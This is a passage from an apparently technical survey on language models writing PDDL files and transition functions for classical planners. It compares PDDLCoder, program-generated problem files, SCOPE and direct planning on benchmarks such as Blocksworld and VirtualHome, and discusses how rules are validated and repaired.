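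There are reasons to doubt the comparison with direct planning. The same o1-preview solved 98% of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, so its score of 5% here suggests that these problems were much harder or that the test was faulty. The smaller o1-mini did worse in Blocksworld with eight attempts (23%) than with one (38%), although extra attempts should not lower a score. Fast Downward found the plans from the generated files and also validated them. If it used the generated rules to validate them, any plan those rules allowed would count as a success, even one that put two blocks on one block.

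### PDDLCoder

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, avoid that weakness by running every final plan in a separate, correct simulation that the language model never sees. Their system works like a coding agent. It receives a short description of the domain and the task, plus the actions' names and essential parameters, and must work out the preconditions and effects itself. It then writes both PDDL files, using tools to edit them, check their syntax and call Fast Downward. It decides which tool to use next, for up to 50 steps.

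In one tool, a second language-model agent reviews the plan. This reviewer sees the English descriptions and the plan but not the PDDL, so a faulty rule cannot mislead it. In one test domain, a robot sorts rings on pegs, and the generated rules often let it move a ring from underneath another, an error similar to the stacking error above. The reviewer can tell from the description that this move is impossible, and the main agent then corrects the rule.

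The test had 106 problems in four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps. All the methods in this table used DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model:

| Method | Files don't parse | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| NL2Plan, which builds the files in fixed stages | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
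| Adapted version of the method by Yu and colleagues | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| Direct planning with step-by-step reasoning | – | – | 27 | 79 |

PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems, compared with 74.5% for direct planning and 45.3% for NL2Plan. Without the reviewer, it did slightly worse than direct planning because 28 of its plans worked under its own rules but failed in the simulation. The planner could not have found those errors even with unlimited time.

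PDDLCoder's lead over direct planning came almost entirely from the Satellite domain, where it solved 34 of 36 problems and direct planning solved 20. In the other three domains combined, PDDLCoder solved 61 of 70 problems and direct planning solved 59. Direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, either leaving out necessary actions or declining to write a plan. It also had only one attempt, while PDDLCoder could revise, which may explain part of the difference. Laule and colleagues ran each method once.

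PDDLCoder processed about 173,000 input tokens per problem, 70 times as many as direct planning, and produced more than four times as much output as direct planning. It also needs a capable model. It solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31B but none with Llama 4 Scout, because 99 of the 106 pairs of files did not parse.

### Programs that write the problem file

A problem file gets longer as the problem gets larger, even when a short description is enough in English. For example, "there are 10,000 blocks, and the even-numbered ones form a single stack" takes one line in English but tens of thousands of lines in PDDL. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore have the language model write a short Python program that generates the problem file. The domain file is given, as in LLM+P.

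They first compared direct planning with ordinary formalizing, in which the model writes out every fact, on 200 Blocksworld problems with detailed descriptions. By 30 blocks, none of the three models they tested solved more than 20% of the problems directly. When formalizing, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell to 30% at 100 blocks, but reached 100% there when it translated one sentence at a time.

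The two percentages measure different things. The planner often crashed or ran out of time on the large problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a problem file as a success if it exactly matched the reference, whereas direct planning had to produce a plan. The difference matters little in Blocksworld, because the simple recipe from the first section solves the problem in any correct file, but in a harder domain the user may have a correct file and still not get a plan.

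On 270 problems with compressed descriptions in four domains, direct planning almost always failed. The two stronger models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded at every size when they wrote programs. As ordinary formalizers, they also did well in Childsnack, the sandwich-serving domain, with up to 100 children, and still scored 80% and 90% with 300. For these models, the main benefit of writing programs was that it took fewer reasoning tokens. On large problems in two of the domains, DeepSeek used 1.5 to nearly 4 times as many tokens to write out the facts as to write a program.

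One mistake in a short program can also cause several errors in its output. In one Childsnack problem, children 2 to 11 waited at the first table, 12 to 21 at the second, and the rest, including child 1, at the third. Qwen's program counted off the groups from child 1 instead. With ten children to a group, that line would put children 1, 11 and 21 at the wrong tables. The file would still parse, and the planner would deliver those children's sandwiches to the wrong places.

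### Finding errors by acting

When nobody has the correct rules, a symbolic model can be checked against observed results. In *Enhancing the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (August 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues had a language model write a transition function in Python, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The agent plans with this function, carries out an action, and records the initial state, the action and the resulting state as a test case. The program runs the function on all the test cases so far and returns the failures to the language model, which revises the code.

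This would catch the faulty stack rule the first time the arm stacked a block. After A goes on C, the function predicts that C is clear, but in the observed state it is not. The mismatch appears before any plan includes stacking a second block on C.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B reached perfect accuracy on Blocksworld problems that needed two, four or six actions. The function that GPT-3.5 wrote stayed below 80% prediction accuracy despite many revisions. The researchers wrote two other functions by hand, one that suggests promising actions and one that rates states. If the suggestions already excluded impossible actions, the language model had little need to learn preconditions.

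Preconditions are also harder to test by acting. An agent discovers that a precondition is missing only when it tries an action that turns out to be impossible, which may do harm outside a simulator. If a precondition is too strict, the agent never tries the action, so no test case contradicts the rule. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) describes a partial remedy. Its system, TheoryCoder, compares predicted and observed transitions in much the same way, but also treats a failure to find any plan as a sign that the rules may be wrong.

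A revision that fixes one case can break others. Chen and colleagues retest the function on every stored case, and *CASSANDRA* (2026) accepts a change only if it also improves predictions for other observed transitions. Dividing the code into smaller units makes it easier to limit what a repair affects. In *One Life to Learn* (2025), the language model writes a separate small rule, with its own precondition and effect, for each change the agent observes.

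*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to facts instead of rules. It uses GPT-4o to build a PDDL problem file from images of a simulated home and to write a plan. A validator checks the plan against the file, and the simulator then carries it out. When a plan passes the validator but fails in the simulator, for example because the robot cannot grasp an object that the file lists as graspable, the system uses the failure to correct the file and then revises the plan.

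The researchers compared the two sources of feedback in VirtualHome, one of their simulators:

| Feedback | Tasks a classical planner could solve from the file | Relevant facts present in the file | Goal conditions achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 80.2% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| Validator only | 86.5% | 57.1% | 80.3% |
| Both | 92.6% | 62.6% | 82.1% |

Both kinds of feedback together gave the most complete files, but the agent achieved about the same share of its goals in all three versions. Even the best version's files lacked more than a third of the relevant facts, yet a planner could find a plan for 92.6% of those files, so solvability was again a poor measure of how well a file matched the world.

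Zhan and colleagues warn that repairing the file from the validator's feedback alone can widen the gap between the file and the real world. If a plan fails because the file doesn't list a mug as graspable, the easiest repair is to list it as graspable. The plan then passes even if the robot can't grasp the mug.

The repairs helped most when tasks began to require actions and facts new to the agent. In the simpler VirtualHome scenes, SCOPE completed 87.6% of such tasks, while NeSyC, an earlier system that uses a classical planner, completed 56.3%. When nothing changed except through the agent's own actions, NeSyC did slightly better, completing 90.1% of tasks compared with SCOPE's 88.2%.

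In these tests, the simulator reported why an action had failed. A real robot would have to infer the reason from its sensors. Executing a plan also reveals only the consequences that someone observes. A robot could slice lettuce on SIMMER's contaminated board without any action failing, so the symbolic model would still lack the rule about contamination.

### When writing a model is worth the effort

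Language models have become so much better at planning directly that generating a symbolic model often adds little. Gemini 3.1 Pro rivals the best classical planners without one, and a PDDL-based system barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's average on PlanBench. None of the studies in this section compares the two approaches using a language model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a single task with few objects, it is probably better to ask a strong language model for the plan and use the remaining budget for a second opinion.

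As problems grow, the plan can become too long for a language model to work out even though the model can still describe the problem correctly. Gemini 3 Flash could describe 100 blocks perfectly but could rarely plan for 30, and direct planning with DeepSeek v4 Flash broke down above 100 objects. Writing a description then works better than planning directly, provided that a planner can solve the resulting file.

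Writing rules takes less work per task when many tasks share them. PDDLCoder writes new rules for every problem, so it repeats that work each time. Guan and colleagues corrected one set of rules per domain and could reuse it for any number of tasks. People had to make 59 comments, but they would otherwise have had to inspect every plan, and an expert who checks a plan by hand needs the same rules in mind anyway.

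Unstated rules are also a problem when the language model plans directly. In the PDDLCoder test, the direct planner had to guess what each action required, and its guesses were not visible in the plan. A PDDL file puts each guess on a separate line, so a person can find a mistaken rule, such as one that leaves the lower block clear after stacking, and correct it before any robot moves. If nobody reads the rules or tests them in the world, the planner's guarantees apply only to the rules in the file.
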